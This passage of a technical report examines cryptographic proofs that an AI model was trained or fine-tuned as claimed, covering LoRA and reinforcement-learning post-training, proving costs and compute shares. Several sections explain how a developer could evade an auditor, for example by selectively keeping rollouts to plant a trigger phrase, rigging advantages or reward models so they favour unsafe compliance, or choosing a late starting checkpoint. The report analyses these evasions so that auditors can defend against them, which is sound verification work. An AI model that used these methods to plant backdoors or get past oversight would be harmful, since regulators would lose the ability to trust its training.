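The prover now needs to prove one weighted sum against the commitment instead of two. If it had falsely claimed 20 instead of 19, it would have to show that the sum is 218, which it could not do. For a thousand claims, the auditor uses successive powers of one random number as the weights. The prover still does some arithmetic for every claim, but it opens the commitment only once.

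In full fine-tuning, each step uses a different matrix, so neither kind of merging works directly. Plain gradient descent allows a partial workaround. The new matrix is the old one minus a multiple of the gradient, and Hyrax commitments can be added and subtracted, so the auditor could compute the commitment to the new matrix from the commitments to the old matrix and the gradient. But the gradient also has N entries, and the prover would have to commit to it or keep track of claims about every earlier gradient. With AdamW's division or rounding after each step, the simple subtraction no longer holds.

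### Provers that cover full training

Two systems show what proving every weight requires on small networks. *zkDL* stacks similar matrices from different layers and steps into one large array and proves all their products in a single sumcheck. It can do this because the prover commits to the inputs and outputs of each activation function, so the proof doesn't have to follow the order of the calculations. The prover also commits to the weights and their gradients at every step.

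The test network, which learned to classify small images, had eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 10 million parameters. With batches of 64 on an A100, proving took 49 seconds per step without merging, 6.2 seconds when the prover merged the layers within a step, and 0.84 seconds when it merged 16 steps. Merging 1,024 steps didn't reduce proving time further because the card's memory was full, but it shrank the proof from 85 kilobytes per step to 33 bytes. The prover also has to keep every checkpoint in a merged group. Raising the batch from 16 to 64 images barely changed the proving time, probably because the network has far more weights than activations. An abstract of the first version, which the cryptology association IACR (2023) circulated that July, claimed under a minute per step for 200 million parameters, but the later version reports tests only on smaller networks.

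The second system, Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, takes 15 minutes to prove each training iteration on a batch of 16 images. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes that the model is a simplified version of the image network VGG-11, with fewer parameters than the original. Proving is slow, but the auditor gets a single 1.63 MB proof that takes 130 milliseconds to check, no matter how many iterations it covers.

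| System | Model | Batch | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Fully connected, 10 million parameters | 64 images | 0.86 s |
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 16 images | About 15 min |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | Not listed | 328 s |
| VeriLoRA | OPT 13B, adapters only | 1 text | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments |

The number of parameters alone does not predict proving time. zkDL's and Kaizen's times differ by a factor of about a thousand on networks of the same size. A convolutional network like VGG-11 reuses each weight at many positions in an image, so it has many more activations to prove for the same number of parameters. Kaizen also spends time combining its proofs.

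No later system in the 2025 and 2026 sources proves full training of a large language model. Liang and colleagues (October 2026) call proving every backward pass at that scale impractical with current techniques, and they still compare their system with Kaizen and ZKAudit. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that any proof that follows training iteration by iteration takes work proportional to the number of iterations, and they look for another way to prove that a model was trained correctly. LoRA doesn't remove this dependence on the number of iterations either.

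If zkDL's proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 7-billion-parameter network without attention would take about ten minutes per step. Committing to 7 billion weights and 7 billion gradients would take nearly eight minutes, based on VeriLoRA's commitment times. An extrapolation by a factor of 700 is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but it suggests that a full fine-tuning proof would need several minutes per step for the changing weights alone.

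### Where the large saving comes from

Suppose a developer trains a base model on 2 trillion tokens and then fine-tunes it with LoRA on 100 million.

> Pre-training: 6N × 2,000,000,000,000 tokens
>
> LoRA stage: 4N × 100,000,000 tokens
>
> Ratio: 1.5 × 20,000 = 30,000

With 7 billion parameters, pre-training takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and the LoRA stage takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of 30,000. Model size cancels out of this ratio. A factor of 20,000 comes from training on fewer tokens, and a developer who fine-tuned every weight would get it too. LoRA contributes only the remaining factor of 1.5. As the previous sections showed, the ratio for proving time could differ, but it would still mostly reflect how much less text the stage covers.

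A developer also cannot use LoRA to make pre-training easier to prove. According to Thinking Machines Lab, researchers agree that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on very large datasets like those used in pre-training, which exceed what the adapters can store. The adapters have enough capacity for datasets of the size typical in post-training.

### What a thousand steps might cost

Even the small fine-tuning stage takes a long time to prove with current software. A stage of 1,000 steps with 16 texts each has 16,000 texts to prove. If each takes as long as the single text in VeriLoRA's slowest test, 249 seconds on OPT 13B, the proof would take 46 days on one A100. The time for commitments depends on how often the prover has to make them.

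| If the prover commits | Commitments | Commitments and proving |
|---|---|---|
| Again for every text | 103 days | 149 days |
| Again for every step | 6.4 days | 53 days |
| Once for the whole stage | 9 minutes | 46 days |

Liao and colleagues say the commitments are to the model's weights, so a good implementation should come close to the last row. Their paper does not give separate times for commitments to activations, which would have to be repeated for every text because the activations change. If the 554 seconds include some of these commitments, the true figure lies between the rows.

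The middle row is roughly the minimum for full fine-tuning, because its weights change once per step. Committing to the gradients as well would double it to about 13 days. With batches of 16, LoRA avoids 6 to 13 days of commitments but still requires 46 days of proving. With batches of one, proving would take only 3 days, less than the commitments LoRA avoids. A prover for full fine-tuning would also have to do extra work for the optimiser and the weight gradients, which nobody has measured at this scale.

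The 46-day estimate could be too low or too high. Longer texts would take disproportionately more time to prove because of the attention scores, and using AdamW, putting adapters on more matrices and combining thousands of proofs into one would also add time. Merging the checks on the frozen matrices across texts would reduce the time, so scaling linearly may overstate how long a well-designed prover would take.

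For comparison, Liao and colleagues measured 1.25 seconds for an ordinary training step with one text on an 8-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 16,000 texts take less than six hours. The developer could shorten the wait for the proof by using more processors. Training steps must run in order, but once training has finished, the prover knows the adapters at every step and can prove different steps at the same time. A hundred A100s could in principle finish the proof in about 11 hours, though the total computation would be the same.

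### Ways to cut the cost

If the developer put adapters only in the upper layers, training would have to pass errors back only as far as the lowest adapter. In a 40-layer model with adapters in the top ten, a text goes forward through 40 layers and back through ten, instead of 40 each way. If proving a layer takes as long in one direction as in the other, the 46 days fall to 29. This can save at most half, since the forward pass always covers all the layers. It also restricts what the model can learn, so the developer would have to test whether a refusal-training stage works as well with only a quarter of the layers adapted.

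Putting adapters only in the upper layers also lets the prover reuse activations. With no adapters in the lower 30 layers, a given text produces the same activations there at every step. The prover can prove them once, commit to the result and start from it whenever the text comes up again. If the 16,000 texts are 4,000 texts used four times each, each use takes on average ten layer passes forward, ten back and a quarter of the 30 lower-layer passes. That is 27.5 layer passes instead of 80, which reduces the 46 days to 16.

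At 512 tokens per text and 5,120 numbers per token, the stored activations take about 21 GB, and committing to them would take roughly as long as committing to the model once. The method saves nothing if the developer uses each text only once. It also fails with VeriLoRA's arrangement, which has an adapter in every layer, because the first update changes the activations in all layers.

A public base model saves the prover little work. If the auditor has the weights, it can compute the blends of W itself, and the prover does not need to commit to W or prove anything about it on its own. Anyone could also publish a commitment to a popular open model for everyone who modifies it to use. But a prover that reuses its commitments would otherwise spend only nine minutes on them. The training texts are still secret, and so are the activations they produce in every frozen layer, so the prover still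 has to prove the forward and backward passes. If the texts were public too, the auditor could repeat the training itself, which in this example would take hours instead of weeks.

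## Can reinforcement learning post-training be proved?

The proofs described so far need a dataset that the company fixes before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training texts during the run. The company can't commit to these texts in advance, because they depend on weights that change as training proceeds. A proof would have to show where the texts came from as well as what the model learned from them. No prover discussed above, including VeriLoRA, does both.

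### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the company trains its model on arithmetic and gives it the problem 17 × 24. The model writes four answers, known as *rollouts*, one token at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software draws one entry at random according to those probabilities. A small program compares each final answer with 408 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If only the first rollout is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

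The *advantage* of a rollout measures how much better it did than expected. GRPO, a common method, uses the group's average reward as the expected reward. The average here is 0.25, so the advantages are 0.75 for the first rollout and −0.25 for each of the others. GRPO usually also divides these by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward, so a proof would have to cover that network's updates too.

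The update makes tokens in good rollouts more likely and tokens in bad ones less likely. To keep one batch from changing the model too much, the loss compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. If r is the ratio of the two and A the advantage, the update tries to increase

> min(r·A, clip(r)·A), where clip(r) keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a token in the correct rollout had probability 0.10 at generation and has 0.13 after a few updates on the same batch. Then r is 1.3, and the two products are 0.975 and 0.9. The smaller one, 0.9, is the clipped product, which doesn't depend on the weights, so this token stops contributing to the gradient. In a wrong rollout, the products would be −0.325 and −0.3. The smaller one, −0.325, is the unclipped product, so the update keeps pushing the token's probability down.

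Many recipes also penalise the model for drifting away from a frozen *reference model*, usually the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning.

| Part of a step | Fixed dataset | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | The company commits to them beforehand | The proof must show that the current model generated them |
| What counts as good | The texts themselves | A reward for each rollout |
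| Weight of each text | Usually equal | The advantage, which depends on the other rollouts |
| Loss | The same formula for every token | A comparison decides which tokens count |
| Other models | None | A reference model, and sometimes a reward model or a reward predictor |

### What the procedure statement becomes

In principle, the procedure statement needs little change. In W₁ = Train_R(W₀, D; s), the dataset D now holds the problems and their answers, and the recipe R includes the sampling rule and the reward. The rollouts, like the activations and gradients, are intermediate values determined by W₀, D, R and s.

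*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) lists what a proof of reinforcement learning post-training would require. The developer must commit to the random seeds and sampling settings, and prove that the committed model produces the stored rollouts with them. The developer must also tie the reference model to a known checkpoint, fix the reward, and prove the clipping decision for each sampled token. The list extends a design for pre-training that exists only as a proposal. The paper counts DPO as reinforcement learning, but DPO usually trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so an ordinary stage proof could cover that form with an extra pass through the reference model.

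The list takes for granted that the recipe determines everything that happens in the run. Tools, timing and rounding can all break that assumption.

### Checking that the model wrote a rollout

Software uses a random number to choose a token from the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "408" a probability of 0.5, "398" 0.3 and "418" 0.2. A random number below 0.5 selects "408", one between 0.5 and 0.8 selects "398", and a higher one selects "418". If the number is 0.62, the token must be "398". The recipe can derive each random number by hashing the seed with the update, problem, rollout and position. A prover then only has to show that 0.62 lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

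As in ordinary fine-tuning, the auditor should draw the seed after the company has made its commitments, so that the company can't try out seeds. One seed is enough for the whole run, because every later rollout follows from it.

The proof doesn't have to repeat the slow, token-by-token generation. The probabilities for each token depend only on the tokens before it, so a single forward pass over the completed text computes them all. Proving a rollout therefore takes about as much computation as proving that the model processed a text of that length.

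### What FlashProve proves

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports the fastest published proving speeds for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Maverick was the test model for FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026 that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor with 24 processor cores.

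This rate counts both prompt and answer tokens. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 requests. With 1,024 tokens per request, that is 24,576 tokens, or about 110 per second. A request run alone reaches only 17 tokens per second, so a company would need to prove rollouts in batches, which is easy when it has thousands of them.

A proof covers only the positions that the verifier asks about. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked one generated token per request. That would not be enough for training, where one altered word can matter, but when Anthropic also tested a check of every token in the reply, it measured no difference in speed. This makes sense because the proof has to cover the forward pass over the whole text either way.

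The way FlashProve chooses tokens is a bigger problem. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the proof covers deterministic decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token. All four rollouts for 17 × 24 would then be identical and earn the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. FlashProve has a looser mode that accepts other tokens within set limits, but Ticong notes that passing it does not establish how the text was generated. A hand-written rollout could pass if the model assigned its tokens high enough probability.

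A version for reinforcement learning would have to add the check on random numbers described above. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes one in a separate design that works with ordinary floating-point models. The provider commits to its sampling rule and a secret key, and the proof tests a random selection of computations and tokens. The default settings would be far too loose for training. They guarantee detection only when at least half the generated tokens break the sampling rule, so a company could write nearly half of every rollout itself. Lowering the limit to 10 percent makes proving take 6.6 times as much computation, and the company could still write nearly 10 percent. The design also doesn't protect against a provider that retries its own random number, which matters much more to an auditor of training than to a chatbot customer. The paper is a single-author preprint, and a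 proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

### What proving the rollouts would cost

A run of 1,000 updates, with 500 problems per update, 16 rollouts per problem and 1,000 tokens per rollout, would generate 8 million rollouts and 8 billion tokens.

> 8,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 110 tokens per second ≈ 73 million seconds ≈ 840 days on one H100

Rollouts don't depend on each other once generated, so 1,000 processors could do this in less than a day. The estimate ignores prompts, and would rise to 1,120 days if they made up a quarter of each text.

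In Anthropic's comparison, proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for running language models, takes to read the same text. At that ratio, vLLM would need 9 to 12 H100-days to read the text without proofs. Generating text takes longer than reading it, so proving would take a smaller multiple of the GPU time actually spent on the rollouts.

FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model. A provider does this once and can then answer about 16 million requests, but reinforcement learning produces a new model with every update. A thousand commitments take 27 days, which is short compared with 840 days. If the company updated the model after every 64 rollouts, the same 8 billion tokens would need 125,000 commitments, which would take more than nine years. LoRA could help if the prover kept the adapters separate from the frozen weights. If the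 company merges the adapters into the model before rounding it to four bits, any weight may change and the prover has to commit to the whole model again.

The update would take far longer to prove than the rollouts. If proving the update took 249 seconds per rollout, as long as VeriLoRA's slowest test, proving all the updates would take about 23,000 days on one A100.

| Part of the run | GPU-days | Basis |
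|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 840 | FlashProve's rate |
| Reference model's probabilities | 840 | The same rate and model size |
| Scores from a reward model of the same size | 840 | The same rate |
| Commitments to the weights | 27 | 39 minutes per update |
| Updates | 23,000 | VeriLoRA's time for one text on OPT 13B |

The last row is much less certain than the others. It comes from older software on a different model and processor, with texts of unknown length, and it assumes a single pass over each rollout. FlashProve's progress suggests that a newer prover could reduce the figure a lot. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's report, an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, over 5,000 times slower than FlashProve. Nobody has published a comparable improvement for the backward pass.

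The rollout figure may also be too low for many current uses of reinforcement learning. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while a model reasoning through a hard problem may write tens of thousands. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a start-up, claims a limit of 16,000 tokens. Attestable describes its results as alpha measurements, and Infobae reports that it has not published its code.

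A company also can't simply connect FlashProve to VeriLoRA. The rollout proof and the update proof must refer to the same weights. But VeriLoRA calculates modulo a prime near 2²⁵⁴, while FlashProve uses a 64-bit field and a different kind of commitment, as *Sable* (2026) describes, so the prover would also have to prove that both commitments hold the same model. FlashProve also works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. *Sable* proves ordinary dense models in about the same time per active parameter, but its proofs don't yet hide the weights.

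### Getting the same text twice

With random sampling, a small rounding difference can change the output. Suppose the random number is 0.505. If one processor calculates a probability of 0.50 for "408", the software selects "398". If another calculates 0.51, the software selects "408", and the two rollouts may have little in common from then on. If rounding changes one draw in 10,000, a rollout of 1,000 tokens comes out the same about 90 percent of the time, and a rollout of 10,000 tokens about 37 percent of the time.

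Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that even with random sampling removed, so that a model always picks its most likely token, it can give different answers to the same prompt, including on one's own hardware. This is partly because servers process many requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a processor adds numbers. Batch-invariant software keeps the order the same for every batch size. But Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, report that even the same model, prompt and software produce different outputs on different GPUs. A company that wants repeatable rollouts therefore has to keep the hardware the same as well as the software.

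Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the running time for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Other set-ups have more overhead. When a developer splits individual matrices across processors, the deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. These figures don't include generation, which would also have to be repeatable for reinforcement learning.

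Even a perfectly repeatable floating-point run is hard to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove floating-point operations directly, and they estimate 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Proving a single matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B exactly would take about 50 trillion constraints, or 580 days at the million constraints per second they assume for one GPU. They plan to check a random sample of the results instead.

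FlashProve avoids the problem by proving an integer version of the model, but the company then has to generate its rollouts with that version too. Anthropic scored 192 replies that ordinary floating-point software had generated, and Ticong reports that none of them matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest company that generated its rollouts with floating-point software could expect most of its proofs to fail.

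The auditor could allow for rounding by checking each token against the text that actually precedes it, so that one changed draw counts as one mismatch. A careful rule would accept a mismatch only when the random number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens. If that happens once in 10,000 tokens, a dishonest company can still choose between two tokens at 800,000 places in the example run, and it can change the token only at the places that suit it.

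### Two programs and one threshold

Companies usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed and often using less precise numbers, and train with another. The two programs can give different probabilities for the same token even with the same weights. If the generator calculates 0.10 and the trainer 0.11, the ratio r is 1.1 before any update.

The recipe must specify which program supplies the old probability. If the generator does, the proof must cover the arithmetic of both programs. If the trainer recalculates it, the prover can compute r using only the trainer's arithmetic, but must still show that the generator drew the tokens correctly. If the generator uses four-bit weights, the prover must also show that they were correctly rounded from the current checkpoint. Anthropic's test did not need this check, because it took its four-bit weights from a third party and treated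 them as the model.

Clipping makes such differences more serious. For a token in a good rollout, a ratio of 1.199 leaves the gradient at nearly full strength, while 1.201 reduces it to zero. A proof with a margin for rounding would have to let the company choose either outcome near the limit. The comparison itself adds little computation, since it is one check per token, compared with billions of multiplications in the forward pass.

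A simpler recipe would use the same arithmetic for generation and training and make only one update per batch. Every ratio would then be exactly 1 when the company calculates the gradient, so clipping would never apply. The rollout proof and the update proof would also share their forward pass, because both run the same weights on the same text. However, the company would have to generate more text, since it could not use a batch for several updates.

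### Where the reward comes from

For a first demonstration, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend mathematics and code with rule-based rewards, in the style of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reward rule can be part of the public recipe, so the auditor can read it and doesn't need to examine how a reward model was trained.

Rewards for mathematics look much easier to prove than rewards for code, though. Comparing an answer with 408 takes almost no computation. To reward code, the prover has to run the model's program on test cases and prove that run with a zero-knowledge virtual machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count one processor instruction as roughly one constraint. On that basis, a test that takes a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor, or about 30 million instructions, takes 30 seconds to prove. Proving 8 million rollouts' tests would take 2,800 GPU-days, more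 than three times as long as proving the rollouts themselves. The recipe would also need to limit tests by instruction count instead of seconds, because a program that times out on one machine may finish on another.

Safety training is harder to fit into this scheme. Companies often use a trained reward model to judge whether an answer properly refuses a dangerous request or needlessly refuses a harmless one. The prover can commit to that model and prove its score for every rollout. But a company could train a reward model to give high scores to any answer containing a certain phrase, and the proof would still correctly show that the chatbot had learned from those scores.

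Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would give the reward model its own training commitment and refer to it in the recipe. The auditor would then have two stages to examine, and the reward model's training data raises the same questions as any other secret dataset. If the company buys reward scores from another provider, that provider would also have to supply proofs of inference.

### Tools and late rollouts

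When a company trains a model to use tools, parts of each rollout come from outside the model. The model may write a search query, receive a web page and continue from there. A proof can show that the model's tokens follow from that page, but not that the page is genuine. Song explicitly leaves the truth of tool outputs outside the guarantee. Developers usually don't train the model to reproduce tool outputs, but these outputs affect everything the model writes next and often the reward. A company that controls the search results can therefore steer the training without breaking any rule in the proof.

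A calculator or a frozen copy of a database is easier to handle, because the company can commit to it and prove its answers. For a live website, the auditor needs a record signed by someone else and has to trust whoever signs it. A simulated office or a game falls between the two. The prover could in principle include the whole simulator in the proof, and the computation needed would depend on how many instructions the simulator runs.

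Timing gives the company a similar choice. To keep all their processors busy, many developers have some generate rollouts with slightly old weights while others update the model. The batch each rollout ends up in then depends on which processors finish first, and a random seed doesn't determine that order. The company can log which weights generated each rollout and which batch used it, then prove that each rollout came from the logged checkpoint. But because the company writes the log itself, it could generate 1,000 rollouts for a batch of 500, drop the ones it dislikes, and report that they arrived late.

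A strict recipe could require the company to use every rollout exactly once, in a fixed order and within a fixed number of updates, but some processors would then have to wait for the longest rollouts to finish. The auditor could instead accept a small share of dropped rollouts, provided the company commits to them and proves how it generated them. The regulator could then test whether the dropped rollouts differ from the rest.

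### Committing to the rollouts as data

The company might propose to skip all this and prove only the updates, committing to the finished rollouts and their advantages as if they were an ordinary dataset. The proof would show that training on these texts, with these advantages, turned W₀ into W₁. The regulator would have to trust the company about where the texts came from.

In the simplest fraud, the company writes the rollouts itself and assigns whatever advantages it likes. It could give a positive advantage to answers that comply with dangerous requests and a negative one to refusals. If the company also had to prove the rewards, it could not assign them at will, and for mathematics this would take little extra computation.

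The company could still choose which rollouts to train on. Suppose an odd phrase appears in 1 percent of the model's answers to arithmetic problems. The company generates several hundred answers to each problem, then keeps correct answers that contain the phrase and wrong answers that don't. The model wrote every answer and every reward is right, but the update teaches the phrase along with the arithmetic. Testing whether each answer is plausible for the model would not reveal the selection, because every answer is plausible. Only a rule that fixes in advance which rollouts the company must use can prevent it.

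Leaving out the rollout proof also saves little computation. With one update per batch, the update proof already contains the forward pass that gives the probability of every token, so adding the check on random numbers takes little extra work. If the two proofs can't share the pass, a separate rollout proof takes 840 GPU-days in the example, compared with 23,000 for the updates at VeriLoRA's speed. By leaving it out, the company would save less than 4 percent and give up the claim that the model learned from its own answers. The saving would be a larger share of the total if update proofs became much faster.

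### Checking a sample of the rollouts

The auditor could also settle for spot checks, as in AFTUNE, asking for proofs of a random sample of rollouts. If the company faked 1 percent of rollouts, 460 checks would find at least one fake with 99 percent probability. At FlashProve's rate, those checks would take a little over an hour.

One percent may be too high a limit, however. In the vTune experiments, about 0.5 percent of the training examples were enough to plant a phrase in a model. Finding that share of fakes with the same certainty takes 919 checks, or less than two and a half hours. A company that needed only 100 fake rollouts out of 8 million would almost certainly go undetected. The company also has to commit to all its checkpoints before it learns which rollouts the auditor will pick, so the 27 days of commitments remain unless a kind that takes less computation can replace them.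 The updates need separate checks, because showing that the rollouts are genuine doesn't show what the company did with them.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) applies sampling within a single computation. The prover commits to a record of the model's intermediate values and opens only a few randomly chosen paths through it. On Llama-2-7B, this cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The chosen paths could miss a small change to one token's probability, so the method is better suited to detecting large substitutions than subtle ones.

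An auditor with protected access to the weights can recompute rollouts instead of asking for proofs. Song notes that TOPLOC, which compares compact fingerprints of a model's activations, and similar methods work well when the checker has the weights, the full text and the seed. In decentralised reinforcement learning, where volunteers' computers generate rollouts for a central trainer, the trainer has all three and wants to catch volunteers who cheat. The regulator, by contrast, distrusts the trainer and can't see the weights.

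*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way around this. Devices on the data centre's network record the traffic, and machines cut off from any outside network later recompute a random sample. The company's weights stay inside the facility, and the checks can run on ordinary floating-point software. But the regulator has to trust the recording devices and the isolated machines, and still decide how large a rounding difference to accept.

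## How much is saved as post-training grows?

Proving post-training alone takes less work than proving the full training run because the developer doesn't have to prove pre-training, which used to take nearly all of a model's compute. Reinforcement learning has increased post-training's share. If post-training takes half of the compute, leaving out pre-training saves only about half of the work of a full proof.

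### The formula

If post-training accounts for a fraction s of all the compute that went into a model, and every FLOP takes the same effort to prove, then proving the whole run takes 1/s times as much effort as proving post-training alone. That is 100 times as much at a share of 1 percent, 10 times at 10 percent and 2 times at 50 percent.

A FLOP of post-training may take k times as much effort to prove as a FLOP of pre-training, with k above 1, for instance because the prover also has to show that the model generated its own rollouts. If total training compute is 1 and post-training's share is s, proving pre-training takes 1 − s units of effort and proving post-training takes sk. The saving is the effort of proving the whole run divided by the effort of proving only post-training, or (1 − s + sk)/(sk).

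> saving = (1 − s + sk) / (sk)

Suppose a model uses 100 units of training compute, split evenly between pre-training and post-training (s = 0.5), and each unit of post-training takes three times as much compute to prove as a unit of pre-training (k = 3). Proving pre-training takes 50 units and proving post-training takes 150. A full proof therefore takes 200 units, which is 1.33 times as much as a partial proof that covers only post-training.

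| Post-training share s | Saving if k = 1 | Saving if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 167 |
| 1% | 100 | 34 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 85% | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Nobody has measured k, and it could also be below 1. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation can be forward passes that generate and score rollouts. FlashProve proves forward passes much faster than VeriLoRA proves updates, although the two systems ran on different models and processors. With k = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the saving would be 3.

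### What developers have disclosed

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures for three models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn the V3 base model into a reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this took 512 processors about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to generate training data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pre-training cost. Since s is a share of the total, s is at least 0.1/1.1, or 9 percent, for this model.

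The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training took more compute than pre-training. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of the newer model's compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By that figure, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute to modify the model as Moonshot used to make it.

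| Model | Post-training share | Saving if k = 1 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 560 | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.6% | 62 | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | At least 9% | At most 11 | "Cost" |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 50% | Under 2 | "Compute" |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 1.18 | "Compute" |

DeepSeek's older figures are the most reliable, because they are itemised. Cursor's are single sentences in product announcements. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and code but doesn't give post-training's exact share of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about nine days of post-training for the institute's 32-billion-parameter model. It says pre-training took most of the GPU-hours, but post-training and repeated evaluations took a "non-trivial share".

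### GPU-hours and FLOP

A share measured in GPU-hours can overstate s, because a proof has to cover the arithmetic, not the time a processor spends waiting. Generating rollouts one token at a time leaves much of a processor idle, and the prover doesn't have to repeat that generation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning reach 15 to 35 percent of a processor's peak speed, and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 percent. Their appendix gives an even lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 percent.

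Suppose a developer spends equal GPU time on pre-training and reinforcement learning, but pre-training runs at 25 percent of peak speed and reinforcement learning at 10 percent. Reinforcement learning then uses 10 FLOP for every 25 in pre-training, so its share of the total, s, is 29 percent. The saving is a factor of 3.5, compared with 2 if both stages ran at the same speed and s were 50 percent. If reinforcement learning runs at 5 percent of peak speed, s falls to 17 percent and the saving rises to a factor of 6.

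DeepSeek-V3.2's figure may need the same correction. If "cost" means GPU time and the speeds are 25 and 10 percent, its minimum share falls from 9 to about 4 percent, and the largest possible saving rises from 11-fold to 26-fold. Cursor's share would fall from 85 to 69 percent, which would still save only a factor of 1.4.

### Estimates for closed models

Most developers of closed models don't publish how they divide compute between pre-training and post-training. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, most language models until recently used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which makes s about 1 percent. Only two tenfold increases in post-training compute would bring s to 50 percent. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. It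 did not expect such growth to last much more than a year, since post-training would by then make up most of the budget.

The share can also rise without growth in post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with a developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Newer post-training methods could let the developer reach the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. Then s rises from 1 to 9 percent and the saving drops from about 100-fold to 11-fold, even though the post-training proof costs the same as before. The dollar amounts are rough illustrations, not figures from OpenAI's accounts.

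xAI has not disclosed s for Grok 4. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but this doesn't determine s without the amount for Grok 3. Some observers read a chart from the launch as showing equal amounts of pre-training and reinforcement learning. If they are right and the chart shows GPU time, the correction above would put s at around 17 to 29 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours in total but doesn't divide them between stages, and it calls xAI's public statements "often vague".

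OpenAI has likewise said that o3 took ten times as much training compute as o1, but has not given either amount. Neither the developers' statements nor the Epoch AI analyses discussed here give the split between pre-training and post-training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026, so a saving calculated for one of those models would be a guess.

### Where post-training begins

A proof of post-training starts from a checkpoint, W₀, regardless of what the developer calls the training before and after it. In the formula, s is therefore the share of compute spent after W₀, so moving W₀ can greatly change the saving.

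*Continued pre-training* is further training on large amounts of text after the main run, for instance to teach a model to handle longer documents. For DeepSeek-V3, the proof could either include or exclude the 119,000 hours of context extension. The saving is a factor of 560 if the proof excludes them and 22 if it includes them, because s is then 4.4 percent.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had a larger continued pre-training stage, which used 944 billion tokens to adapt the model to a form of attention that takes less compute. Suppose its original pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, as V3's did, each token took about the same compute in both stages, and post-training took 10 percent as much compute as the original pre-training. The saving is then a factor of about 12 if the proof starts after continued pre-training and about 7 if it starts before. Cursor's 85 percent figure for Composer 2.5 also includes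 continued pre-training, but the company doesn't say how much.

A developer can take advantage of this by choosing a late W₀. It could run half of its reinforcement learning, call the result its base model, and prove only the other half, which would halve the proving work. If the real base model's weights are published, the auditor can insist on them as the starting point. If not, the auditor should ask for a commitment to the checkpoint from before any post-training.

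### Models that teach other models

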